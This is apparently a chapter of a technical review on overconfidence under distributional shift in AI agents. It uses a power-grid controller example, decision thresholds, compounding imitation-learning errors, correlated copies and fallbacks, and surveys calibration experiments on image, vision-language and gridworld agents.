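With two classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $a = 10$, any input more than 2.5 units from the nearest example receives a confidence between 49% and 51%. Whether a model is highly confident on distant inputs therefore depends on its design. However, the guarantee requires a suitable measure of distance. Two photographs of the same scene can differ greatly pixel by pixel, and distances between learned features are unreliable where the features overlap, as Li and colleagues found with cats and dogs. Measuring distance also doesn't help when familiar readings acquire a new meaning.

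Another approach is to train a network to give low confidence on examples of strange inputs. Hein and colleagues did this with noise, and their network's average confidence on noise fell from 83% to 10%, the lowest value possible with ten classes. On photographs of unfamiliar objects, it stayed at 76%. The method assumes that the strange inputs chosen for training resemble those that occur in use. It can also reduce accuracy on altered versions of familiar images. In a test by Li and colleagues that used unrelated photographs as the strange inputs, this accuracy fell by more than 10%.

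Feedback from the world weakens the two-worlds argument more directly, because it shows whether some of the model's judgements were right. If the model is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that its first three checked judgements are all wrong is $0.05^3$, or one in 8,000. Three such failures would therefore be strong evidence for world B. An agent can also seek feedback before committing to an action, for instance by sending a little extra power and observing the voltage, which should recover if it was low (world A) and rise too high if it was normal (world B).

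Such a test needs a voltage measurement that does not rely on the wrongly scaled meters, because their feedback may repeat the error in the original readings. It also needs a first step small enough to be safe whether the readings are right or wrong. If the effects of an action take hours to appear, or if even the smallest available action is dangerous, the result comes too late to inform the decision.

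## Theory of how a wrong belief becomes a harmful action

An agent that cannot test its judgement before acting has to rely on the probabilities it already has. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the usual rule, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost under those probabilities. The rule is sound if the probabilities are right, but it can recommend a harmful action if they are too high.

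### The action threshold

Suppose an agent assigns probability $p$ to a region being short of power. Sending extra power brings a benefit $B$ if the region is short and causes an overload costing $C$ if it is not. Holding back counts as zero. The agent sends the power if

$$pB > (1-p)C, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

With $B = 1$ and $C = 20$, the threshold is 20/21, or 95.2%. At 97% confidence, the expected result is $0.97 \times 1 - 0.03 \times 20 = 0.37$, so the agent acts. If its confidence is calibrated, it gains that amount per action on average.

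Suppose conditions change, and the agent still reports 97% confidence but is right only 70% of the time. The average payoff per action is then $0.70 \times 1 - 0.30 \times 20 = -5.3$. If its confidence had also fallen to 70%, the agent would not have acted and would have lost nothing.

The agent's calculation still gives +0.37, so neither that calculation nor a safety rule based on the same 97% reveals the problem.

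Assigning a higher cost to overloads raises the threshold, but this may not stop the agent from acting on a wrong belief. The agent acts when the odds, $p/(1-p)$, exceed $C/B$. In the previous section's example, a supply gap far outside the training records produced a confidence of 99.995%, or odds of about 22,000 to 1. The agent would send the power unless the cost of an overload was more than about 22,000 times the benefit of relieving a shortage.

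### Why errors near the threshold matter most

The effect of a calibration error depends on whether it moves the agent across the threshold. The table uses the same costs as before.

| Reported confidence | Actual share correct | Does the agent act? | Average result per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 97% | Yes | +0.37 |
| 97% | 96% | Yes | +0.16 |
| 96% | 94% | Yes | −0.26 |
| 97% | 70% | Yes | −5.3 |
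| 60% | 33% | No | 0 |
| 90% | 98% | No | 0, though acting would have gained 0.58 |

The gap of two percentage points in the third row causes harm, although the much larger gap of 27 points in the fifth row does not. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) makes the general point that good calibration is essential where the better choice switches from one action to the other. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) applies the same threshold rule to medical images and finds that the value of a set of probabilities depends on where they lie relative to the threshold.

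Average accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to harm. Suppose an agent runs for 1,000 hours. In 900 of them it reports a 1% chance of a shortage, and shortages occur in 9. In the other 100 it reports a 97% chance, and shortages occur in 70. The answer it considers more probable is right 96.1% of the time, but it acts in the 100 hours when it reports 97% and loses 530 units overall. An agent that ignored its meters and always reported the average chance, 7.9%, would be right only 92.1% of the time, but it would never act and so would lose nothing.

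Expected calibration error has a similar weakness. When payoffs are bounded, it gives an upper bound on how much a decision-maker can lose by trusting a model, but *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) calls this bound loose. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes an alternative that measures the payoff lost by trusting the model, either for one specified decision or in the worst case over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. For a grid agent with known costs, the loss on its own decision is more useful than the worst case.

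Even with a calibrated model, an agent can take actions that are good on average but harmful in some conditions. Suppose that nine in ten of the hours rated 97% are ordinary evenings, when the region is always short, and the rest are stormy evenings, when it is short 70% of the time. The average is exactly 97%. The agent gains 1 per action on ordinary evenings and loses an average of 5.3 on stormy ones, for an overall average gain of 0.37. If it could tell the two apart, it would not act on stormy evenings and would average 0.90. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) calls this kind of shortfall grouping loss and derives bounds on it, as well as an expression for the shortfall caused by miscalibration.

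If a stormy season makes every evening stormy, the agent's accuracy falls from 97% to 70% while its confidence stays the same. This is covariate shift, because only the mix of weather has changed. The agent would have passed a calibration test on the old mix.

### How errors grow over a sequence of actions

An agent's actions also affect which situations it meets next. The clearest theory of this comes from imitation learning, in which an agent learns from records of an expert's behaviour. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats each recorded situation as an input and the expert's action as the correct answer. The records contain only situations that the expert's actions led to. Skilled grid operators rarely overload lines, so their records include few examples of how to recover from an overload. One mistake can take the agent into situations that the records barely cover, where it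 may make more mistakes.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the theorem. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $\epsilon$ be the agent's average error rate in the situations the expert encounters. Over $T$ steps, the agent's total cost $J(\hat\pi)$ and the expert's total cost $J(\pi^*)$ satisfy

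$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the extra cost can reach $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$ units. If each mistake added one unit of cost and had no further effect, the expected extra cost would be only 0.1.

The figure of 10 is an upper bound on the expected loss. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the quadratic growth using the example of an agent that never recovers from its first mistake. If the chance of a first mistake is 0.001 at every step, such an agent loses about 4.9 units on average, because the mistake often comes late or not at all. In the worst case, all the risk falls on the first step. A 10% chance of error there and none afterwards still averages 0.001 per step over 100 steps, but it creates a 10% chance of losing all 100 units, which is an expected loss of 10.

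The theorem covers the number of mistakes but not the agent's confidence. But a model may stay confident in the unfamiliar situations the theorem describes, for the reasons given in the previous section. An agent that became less confident after its first mistake could stop there, while one that stayed confident would carry on. Agents built on language models face a version of the same problem. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of failures in such agents, gives the example of a made-up fact that leads to an incorrect call to a software tool and then influences later steps.

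### Training on the agent's own states

One remedy is to train the agent on the situations that its own actions produce. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), first trains the agent on expert demonstrations. The agent then operates while an expert records what they would have done in each situation it reaches. Developers add these choices to the training data, retrain the agent and repeat.

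The benefit depends on whether mistakes are reversible. Let $\epsilon$ now be the error rate in the agent's own situations, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The bound becomes

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon.$$

If each mistake adds at most 3 units of loss, an agent with the same error rate and length as before loses no more than 0.3. If a mistake can burn out a transformer and spoil all the remaining steps, $u$ can be as large as 100 and the upper bound returns to 10. The method also requires the agent to enter bad situations during training, so on a real grid developers would need a simulator or close supervision.

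*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later showed that quadratic growth is often avoidable even without training data from the situations the agent itself reaches. Its analysis of behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss (the cross-entropy loss of the previous section) bounds the error over whole sequences instead of single steps. If the expert always acts the same way in a given situation, and the agent applies one policy throughout, the bound for a given number of demonstrations grows in proportion to $T$. If the total payoff of a task is also capped, the bound does not grow with $T$. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the agent's loss of payoff did not increase with the length of the task.

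The main result assumes that the policies available to the agent include the expert's own and that the expert's demonstrations contain no mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert who sometimes makes mistakes and an agent that has to match what the expert would achieve without them. The number of demonstrations needed to learn from recordings alone can then grow exponentially with the length of the task. One reason may be that long recordings are rarely free of mistakes. If 5% of an expert's actions are mistakes, only about 0.6% of 100-step recordings contain none. Asking the same expert what to do in the situations the agent itself encounters avoids the exponential growth.

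Errors can also compound more severely when actions are continuous quantities, such as megawatts or steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that they can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems that naturally settle after a disturbance. An error that grows by 10% per step is nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. Like the two-worlds argument, the proof considers two possible systems. The expert policy for each system would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations do not reveal which system the agent is in.

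This result covers agents whose actions vary smoothly with the current situation, with at most some fixed random noise added. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, identify two ways around it. If the system settles by itself, the agent can commit to several actions at a time, so that it does not keep reacting to its own small deviations. If the system does not, developers can add random disturbances during the expert's demonstrations, so that the records include corrections. Neither method requires going back to the expert repeatedly with questions. Under distributional shift, though, an agent that commits to several actions at a time responds later to a change in conditions.

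These theorems cover unfamiliar situations that the agent itself creates. They assume that the surroundings respond to its actions in the same way during training and use. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other physical systems, therefore treats a change in conditions after deployment as a separate cause to check when an agent trained by imitation fails. For example, if a storm takes out a transmission line, even an agent trained extensively on its own mistakes may have no relevant experience.

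### Copies that make the same mistake

When operators run the same model in many places, the copies can all fail at once. Suppose that ten regions each have a controller with a 3% chance of wrongly sending extra power in any hour, and that the grid can absorb two overloads at once. If the errors are independent, three or more controllers fail together in about 0.28% of hours, and all ten fail together less than once in 100 billion years. If the controllers are identical copies receiving similar readings, all ten may fail together in 3% of hours. The average number of failures is 0.3 per hour in both cases, so a planner who looks only at each controller's record cannot tell whether the controllers are likely to fail together.

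Even if only a tenth of each controller's errors come from a cause that affects all ten, such as a storm unlike any in the training records, they all fail together in 0.3% of hours, or about 26 hours a year. Causes local to one region, such as a broken meter, don't have this effect. The proportion of errors the controllers share therefore depends on the inputs as well as the model.

When controllers make the same mistake together, each mistake also does more harm. An overload might do 20 units of harm when neighbouring regions can help and 60 when they are overloaded too. The confidence needed to justify acting then rises from 95.2% to 98.4%. If all ten controllers are right together 97% of the time and wrong together the other 3%, each one's confidence of 97% is perfectly calibrated, but each action loses an average of 0.83 units. Calibrating each controller separately would not fix this,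 because the error is that the assumed harm of an overload is too low.

A majority vote among copies of a controller offers little protection because copies with the same inputs make the same errors. If each controller has a 3% error rate, the majority is wrong about 0.26% of the time with three independent controllers, but 3% of the time with three copies. Syed and colleagues list the risk that cooperating language-model agents will converge on an incorrect view, but their survey does not measure how often this happens.

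Using copies of the same agent can make errors easier to detect. Reports of a severe shortage from ten regions in the same hour may be suspicious even if each report looks plausible on its own. A central monitor could notice this, as long as real shortages seldom affect all ten regions at once. The same reasoning applies to a fleet of vehicles that run identical software.

### When a cautious default is safe

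A fallback that has the agent hold back, stop or ask a person when it is unsure does not prevent harm from confident errors, because an agent that reports 97% confidence has already passed the threshold for acting. Something other than the agent's own doubt has to trigger the fallback, such as a separate monitor or a fixed limit on how much power the agent may send without approval.

The fallback also has to be safe, and holding back is not always safe. If the region contains a hospital that is about to lose power, the benefit of relieving a shortage might be 50 units instead of 1. If an overload still does 20 units of harm, the threshold for sending power falls to 29%. At a calibrated 70% confidence in a shortage, sending power gains 29 units on average, which an agent gives up by holding back. In this region, the more dangerous mistake is a confident belief that there is no shortage.

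A delivery robot on an empty pavement can usually stop with little risk, but a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. Pulling over is safer, but the car must first find a clear hard shoulder, perhaps with the same cameras that have just become unreliable.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) gives a formal account of when an agent that imitates an expert should stop in changed surroundings. The method selects one policy to act and a small set of others as validators from all the policies that agree with the expert's recorded actions. The agent continues while every validator would take the same action and stops at the first disagreement. The method guarantees that the agent rarely stops in the original surroundings and that, in the new ones, its expected performance up to the stopping point is close to the expert's.

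The members of an ordinary ensemble may all rely on the same misleading feature, but the validators can include policies that fit the records while relying on a different feature. However, the method needs recordings of the situations the expert meets in the new surroundings, though not of the expert's actions there. A grid operator might have such recordings some weeks after opening a new line, but not on the first day of an unprecedented storm. The basic guarantee also assumes that the expert would respond to a given situation the same way before and after the change.

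Goel and colleagues give the example of a car trained on dry, sunny roads that pulls over in a blizzard. Their measure of cost counts only the steps before the agent stops, so it leaves out any harm from stopping. The guarantee therefore covers the decision to stop, but engineers must show separately that stopping is safe.

A fallback is safe if it does little harm in every situation the agent might actually be in. Low expected harm is not enough, because the agent would calculate it from the probabilities that are in doubt. The agent must be able to carry out the fallback without relying on the faulty judgement, and the resulting state must stay safe until help arrives. A stopped lift usually stays safe until an engineer comes, but an aircraft circling an airport can run out of fuel. If many copies of the agent are running, the fallback must also be safe when they all take it at once. Ten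 controllers that stop exporting power together could cause the shortage they were meant to relieve, even though one stopping alone may cause no trouble.

### What a check is worth

When no option is safe in every situation, more information may help. Suppose the agent can run a perfectly reliable check before it sends power. With the original losses of 1 and 20, an agent with calibrated 97% confidence in a shortage gains 0.37 per decision on average without the check. With the check, it would act only in real shortages and gain 0.97, so the check is worth up to 0.60. The check is most valuable at the confidence threshold for acting, where it is worth up to 0.95.

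Overconfidence makes a harmful action look worthwhile to an agent and also leads the agent to undervalue checking first. If the agent reports 97% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, the check turns an average loss of 5.3 into an average gain of 0.7, so it is worth 6.0. The agent calculates that it is worth only 0.60, and would therefore skip it if checking reduced the payoff by 1. At a reported confidence of 99.995%, the agent would value the check at less than 0.001.

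Designers can avoid this problem by making the check compulsory. If each check subtracts 1 from the result, a compulsory check lowers the average result per decision by 0.40 when the 97% is accurate, from a gain of 0.37 to a loss of 0.03. When the true figure is 70%, it raises the average by 5.0. The check therefore improves results overall if the true figure is 70% in more than about 7% of the decisions in which the agent would otherwise act. The designer has to estimate that share from another source, such as audits of past actions, because the agent reports 97% in both cases.

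## Experiments on perception models under changed inputs

Researchers change a model's inputs on purpose to find out how often its confidence exceeds its accuracy, as when it reports 97% confidence but is right only 70% of the time. In the standard experiment, they train a model on one dataset, then test it on altered copies of similar examples or on newly collected ones. They know the correct answers, so they can measure accuracy and calibration separately. Accuracy nearly always falls as inputs differ more from the training data, so the main question is whether confidence falls with it.

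### Corrupted photographs

Much of this work uses ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand categories. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of corruption to its test photographs, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression. They applied each kind at five levels of severity. They ask researchers to use the resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C, only for testing and not to train on the corruptions.

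The benchmark's main score, the mean corruption error, compares a network with AlexNet, an early image classifier. For each corruption, the network's error rates at the five severities are added up and divided by the same sum for AlexNet. The score is the average of these ratios over the 15 corruptions, times 100. ResNet-50, a later, widely used network, scored 76.7, meaning that it made about 77% as many errors as AlexNet. On clean photographs it made 55% as many (23.9% against 43.5%), so its advantage was smaller on corrupted images. Counting only the errors that corruption added, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that robustness had, if anything, declined from AlexNet to ResNet.

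ImageNet-C originally recorded only right and wrong answers. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, added confidence. They took networks trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a smaller collection with ten classes, and tested each on 80 altered versions of its test set (16 distortions at five intensities). They compared several ways of producing a confidence figure:

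- the plain output of one network;
- temperature scaling, which divides every score by a constant chosen on familiar data;
- dropout, which runs one network many times with random parts switched off and averages the results;
- an ensemble of ten networks trained from different random starting points.

The table gives the expected calibration error across the altered versions. A quarter of the versions had an error above the upper quartile.

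| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well on familiar images and mild distortions, but its calibration error rose steeply as the distortions grew. Ensembles held up best, and five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble. Doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no improvement under medium or strong distortion, so the ensembles' advantage did not come simply from having more parameters.

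Ensembles did not make confidence reliable in every test. Ovadia and colleagues also tested models that predict clicks on advertisements, replacing some of the category labels in the data with random ones. The ensemble's median calibration error was 0.100, no better than the plain network's 0.097, and temperature scaling raised the error to 0.113. In another test, classifiers trained on DNA from ten classes of bacteria received a mixture of those and 60 unfamiliar classes. Ensembles again did best, but fewer than 65% of their answers at 90% confidence or more were correct. An agent that acted on all those answers would have been wrong more than a third of the time. That share depends on the proportion of unfamiliar bacteria in the mixture, since every answer about them was bound to be wrong.

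### Newer image models

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* repeated such tests in 2021 on 180 models from 16 families. Calibration still worsened with corruption in most of them, but more slowly in some recent families, notably vision transformers, which use the same attention layers as language models. In most families, larger models also stayed better calibrated under shift. More accurate models tended to be better calibrated on unfamiliar images, so a developer could often improve accuracy and calibration together.

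*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that, across models, accuracy on shifted data correlated strongly with accuracy on the original test. This held for new versions of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, satellite images and photographs from wildlife cameras. The correlation was weaker for some synthetic corruptions and for microscope images of tissue. It helps a developer choose between models, but accuracy can still fall sharply on the new data. If three models scored 80%, 85% and 90% on the original test and 50%, 60% and 70% on the new data, the correlation would be perfect even though every model lost at least 20 percentage points. The correlation also does not directly measure the models' confidence.

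*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer networks (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older ones, including ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. On familiar ImageNet photographs, the newer networks were underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time but had a calibration error of 0.094, against 0.038 for the less accurate vision transformer. As corruption increased, calibration error rose for the older networks and fell for the newer ones. The same happened on ImageNet-V2, a fresh set of photographs collected by the original procedure, where the error rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older networks and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones.

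A network's calibration error can fall under shift even when the network does not respond properly to it. In an invented example, a model is right 90% of the time at an average confidence of 80%, and corruption then cuts its accuracy to 75% and its confidence to 77%. The gap shrinks from ten points to two, even though accuracy falls by 15 points and confidence by only three. Hekler and colleagues explain their result in this way. Shift still raised the newer networks' confidence relative to their accuracy, though less than it did for the older ones, but the newer networks started out underconfident, which offset the increase.

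Correcting a model's underconfidence on familiar images removes the margin it provides against overconfidence on shifted ones. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on ordinary photographs from 0.094 to 0.016, but it raised EVA's error on the most severely corrupted images by 0.034. Tuning confidence on familiar data may therefore make it less reliable in the conditions where an agent most needs it to be reliable.

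On ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unusually hard photographs, the newer networks' calibration error stayed close to its level on ordinary photographs, while the older networks' error rose substantially. This comparison favours the newer networks because ImageNet-A includes only photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. The results on ImageNet-V2 are better evidence, since its photographs were not selected to be ones that a particular network misclassified.

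Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the architectures on specialised images, to recognise seven kinds of skin lesion, and then corrupted the test images. Calibration error again rose together with classification error in all four, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. The researchers attribute the earlier robustness to pretraining on vast numbers of similar photographs, but they did not run experiments to separate the effect of pretraining from that of other changes in training.

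*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that, on satellite images, calibration error tended to grow more in models with more rigid internal representations. The association was moderate (a rank correlation of 0.52) and only just statistically significant. It points to a possible mechanism, consistent with the earlier argument that a network insensitive to a change is less able to signal it.

### Confident errors in vision-language models

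Many agents now use a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in words, as their perception module. *OODBench* (2026) sorts images from existing collections, including street scenes from driving datasets, into familiar and unfamiliar cases. Every model it tests scores significantly lower on the harder unfamiliar set. Two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, were often highly confident that an object did not belong to its actual category.

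*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) compares accuracy with confidence, as measured by output probabilities, when the inputs to models that combine several kinds of input are corrupted. At one level of corruption, mean accuracy was about 61%, while no model's average confidence was below 78%. In the most extreme case, Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 70.5% as corruption increased, but its average confidence fell only from 99.7% to 98.5%.

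Those averages imply a minimum share of confident errors. Because confidence averaged 98.5%, at most 15% of the answers had a confidence of 90% or less. Since 29.5% of the answers were wrong, at least 14.5% of all answers were wrong at more than 90% confidence. The true share may have been twice as high.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning before answering made this worse. With written reasoning, six of the eight models stayed at or near 100% confidence no matter how corrupted the inputs were. Their confidence gave no sign that reasoning about an image helped them notice a problem with it.

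Using several different models may give less protection on corrupted inputs than on clean ones. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) compared 14 models in pairs, took the examples that at least one model in a pair got wrong, and measured the share that both got wrong. This overlap averaged 0.17 on clean inputs and 0.49 under the strongest corruption. Some of the rise is expected by chance, because models that fail more often will also fail together more often. Two models with unrelated errors would reach 0.17 if each failed on 29% of examples, and 0.49 if each failed on 66%. The overlap therefore does not establish that the models share a weakness. Either way, a developer who relies on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes will lose some protection.

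### Stated confidence and output probabilities

Developers who use a commercial model often cannot see its output probabilities, so they ask it to state its confidence. In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) did this with GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on images with added noise, blur or compression. The models were overconfident in most of the experiments, and stronger corruption made their calibration worse. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found systematic overconfidence in most models in a wider group, but OpenAI's o3 was well calibrated on every task. Models trained to reason about images were generally better calibrated than others.

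Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared the two kinds of confidence directly. The experiment used 100 photographs of food, each with four possible labels, and degraded them in six ways at three severities. One of the two models, Qwen2-VL-2B, stated an average confidence between 87% and 90% in all 19 conditions. The other model usually failed to give a number.

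Confidence is useful to an agent if it separates right answers from wrong ones. Ferdous measured the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is no better than guessing. With the strongest motion blur, Qwen2-VL's stated confidence scored 57% and the average probability of the words in its answer scored 96%. This comparison is based on about seven errors. Some of the other large gaps between the two measures are based on a single error, because the model was right about 99 times in 100. It is plausible that output probabilities are the better measure for this model, but with so few errors the figures are very imprecise.

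In severe darkness, neither stated confidence nor output probability was useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, while its stated confidence fell by three percentage points and its output probability by six. The second model's accuracy fell to 42%, and its output probabilities also separated right from wrong answers little better than chance. Temperature scaling, tuned on clean photographs, raised Qwen2-VL's calibration error on the dark images from 0.650 to 0.756. Ferdous recommends a separate check of image quality before the picture reaches the model. In this case, the check would only need to measure brightness.

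Research on larger models does not give a simple ranking of the two measures. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews conflicting comparisons in text models and shows that which measure looks better can depend on how they are compared, even when the answers are the same. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) tested many methods of estimating a vision-language model's confidence, and all were overconfident on the four hardest sets of image-based questions.

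A model's stated confidence can also be well calibrated on average without depending on how the model reached its answer. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of the reasoning that Qwen3-VL-8B had written before stating its confidence. The distribution the model stated for its confidence in what it saw barely changed in 64–73% of cases. Confidence that stays the same when the description of the image changes is a poor warning that the description is wrong.

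### The effect of later training

The evidence that later training harms calibration comes mainly from text models. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy improved, but a measure of overconfidence on a separate mathematics test rose from 0.312 to 0.362. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) suggests why such a reward does not correct overconfidence. The model already assigned very high probability to nearly all its sampled answers, so training had few less confident answers to reinforce. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples with correct answers, produced smaller gains in accuracy but much better calibration, including on unfamiliar data.

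*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. An instruction-tuned agent that rereads its own mistaken description of a scene may therefore be poor at catching the mistake.

Training for calibration can help. *M-PFT* (2026) tuned a small set of learned inputs to a vision-language model and tested it on four shifted versions of ImageNet, including sketches and artistic renditions. For the categories used in tuning, ordinary tuning reduced average calibration error from 3.9 to 3.0 percentage points, and a method designed to improve calibration reduced it to 2.0.

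*VL-Calibration* (2026) trains models to report separate confidence in what they see and in how they reason. Visual hallucination, in which the model described features that were absent or different in the image, caused the largest group of the remaining overconfident errors. But the analysis counted any wrong answer above 40% confidence as overconfident, and many agents would not act at that confidence. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* also tested a model trained with this method. Its visual confidence barely responded to changed reasoning in 70–79% of cases, a higher share than before the training. The training had improved average calibration without making the stated confidence depend more on the model's description of the image.

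Specialising a model can remove information that a monitor might have used. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), fine-tuning the image model DINOv2 on ImageNet worsened detection of unfamiliar images on three of four test sets.

### Whether broader training removes the problem

These results have two opposing interpretations. One is that a model trained on enough data seldom receives truly unfamiliar inputs, and that its calibration improves along with its accuracy. The other is that errors become rarer but the model still makes the remaining ones with confidence, and that people check a reliable model less.

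Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that training sets gathered from the web already contain blurred and compressed pictures, so most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer unfamiliar to models trained on those sets. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect exposure to those corruptions instead of an ability to handle new ones. To avoid this problem, the LAION-C benchmark uses six distortions designed to be absent from web data. The best models matched or beat the best human observers on it, which suggests that the improvement in accuracy extends beyond familiar corruptions.

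Better accuracy does not guarantee informative confidence. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested 19 models on a mixture of real and artificial faces. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were more accurate than the average young adult in an earlier study. Yet across the models, confidence was a poor guide to which verdicts were right, and changing the practice images reversed about a quarter of the verdicts on individual portraits. The experiment did not compare familiar faces with unfamiliar ones, so this weakness in confidence on a hard task is not necessarily an effect of distributional shift.

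The amount of training data also has an uncertain effect on calibration. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* pretrained the same kind of network on between 1.3 million and 300 million images. Accuracy rose with more data, but there was no consistent effect on calibration after temperature scaling. For one network, the calibration error was 0.0185 with both the smallest and the largest dataset. These measurements used ordinary ImageNet photographs, so they are evidence against a general link between more data and better calibration, but they do not test that link under shift. The old pattern returned on skin images, which suggests that having data similar to the task may matter more than having more data.

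Average calibration and the share of errors made with high confidence are not enough to determine which of two models is safer. Suppose an old model makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers, 40 of them confident, and a newer one makes 20, 18 of them confident. The share of errors that are confident rises from 40% to 90%, but the number of confident errors falls by more than half. If nobody checks either model, the newer one is safer. But if reviewers caught three-quarters of the old model's confident errors and trust the newer model enough to stop checking, the number of confident errors that get through rises from 10 to 18.

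We therefore need to measure the share of *all* answers that are wrong at a confidence high enough for action, and the share of those that someone catches. The experiments described here provide evidence about only the first. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* comes closest to addressing the second, with a calculation in which a model can hand doubtful images to a person at a fixed penalty. A network with an error rate eight percentage points lower had a smaller total penalty than a slightly better calibrated one, even when up to 70% of images went to the person. This supports choosing accuracy over small gains in calibration, but the calculation sets the rate of checking in advance, so it cannot show whether people would check less as they came to trust the model.

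For common photographs, the measurements mostly support the first view, because newer models make fewer errors and their calibration degrades less. The second view has better support when inputs are specialised, heavily degraded or combined from several sources. Its claim about reduced checking needs evidence from people using the systems.

### What a fixed test set leaves out

All these experiments stop at the model's answer, so estimating harm from their results requires knowing how harmful each kind of mistake would be for a particular agent and how confident that agent must be before it acts. A fixed set of images also gives the agent no chance to correct an error or make it worse. A robot could move closer to a dark object, and a car receives another camera frame a fraction of a second later. The new view may resolve the error, or the agent's first wrong move may lead to an even less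 familiar scene. Multiple-choice questions also leave no option to refuse. Ferdous notes that the models Borszukovszki and colleagues tested were better calibrated when they refused more often.

Finally, the experimenters chose the shifts. ImageNet-C gives snow and JPEG compression equal weight in its average, although a warehouse camera may encounter one constantly and the other never. Severe darkness was one of 19 conditions in Ferdous's experiment, which may be too large a share for a phone used mostly in daylight and too small for a security camera at night, where darkness could be the normal condition. The experiments can identify changes that produce confident errors, but their error rates apply in deployment only if the mix of conditions is similar. They may also omit the most important shifts because nobody thought to include them.

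## Experiments with robots, simulated vehicles and game-playing agents

In a simulator or a game, an agent can act on its judgements, and its mistakes injure nobody. Researchers can change one feature of its surroundings, keep the rest the same and watch what it does.

### A bridge over lava

*AI Safety Gridworlds*, a 2017 paper by Leike and colleagues, includes a test of distributional shift. The agent moves one cell at a time across a small grid and must cross a bridge over a lake of lava to reach a goal. It gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one point for each step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The layout stays the same throughout training, but in the test the bridge is one cell higher or lower.

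The researchers trained two then-recent learning programs, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps each. On the changed layouts, Rainbow averaged −72.5 points and A2C −78.5, even after the researchers discarded the worst quarter of the training runs. An agent that makes no progress all episode scores −100, while one that crosses the bridge promptly scores well above zero. Agents ran straight at the lava, for example, or bumped into the same wall until the episode ended. These scores are now mainly of historical interest because both programs used very small networks, with two hidden layers of 100 units.

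At every step the agents received an accurate map of the grid, including the new position of the lava. But they had trained on a single layout, where a memorised sequence of moves earns as much reward as a rule for avoiding lava, so training did not favour the rule. Leike and colleagues describe two kinds of agent that could pass the test. One senses the lava and steers around it. The other stays as far from the lava as it can in the training layout, which leaves a margin if the lava moves slightly.

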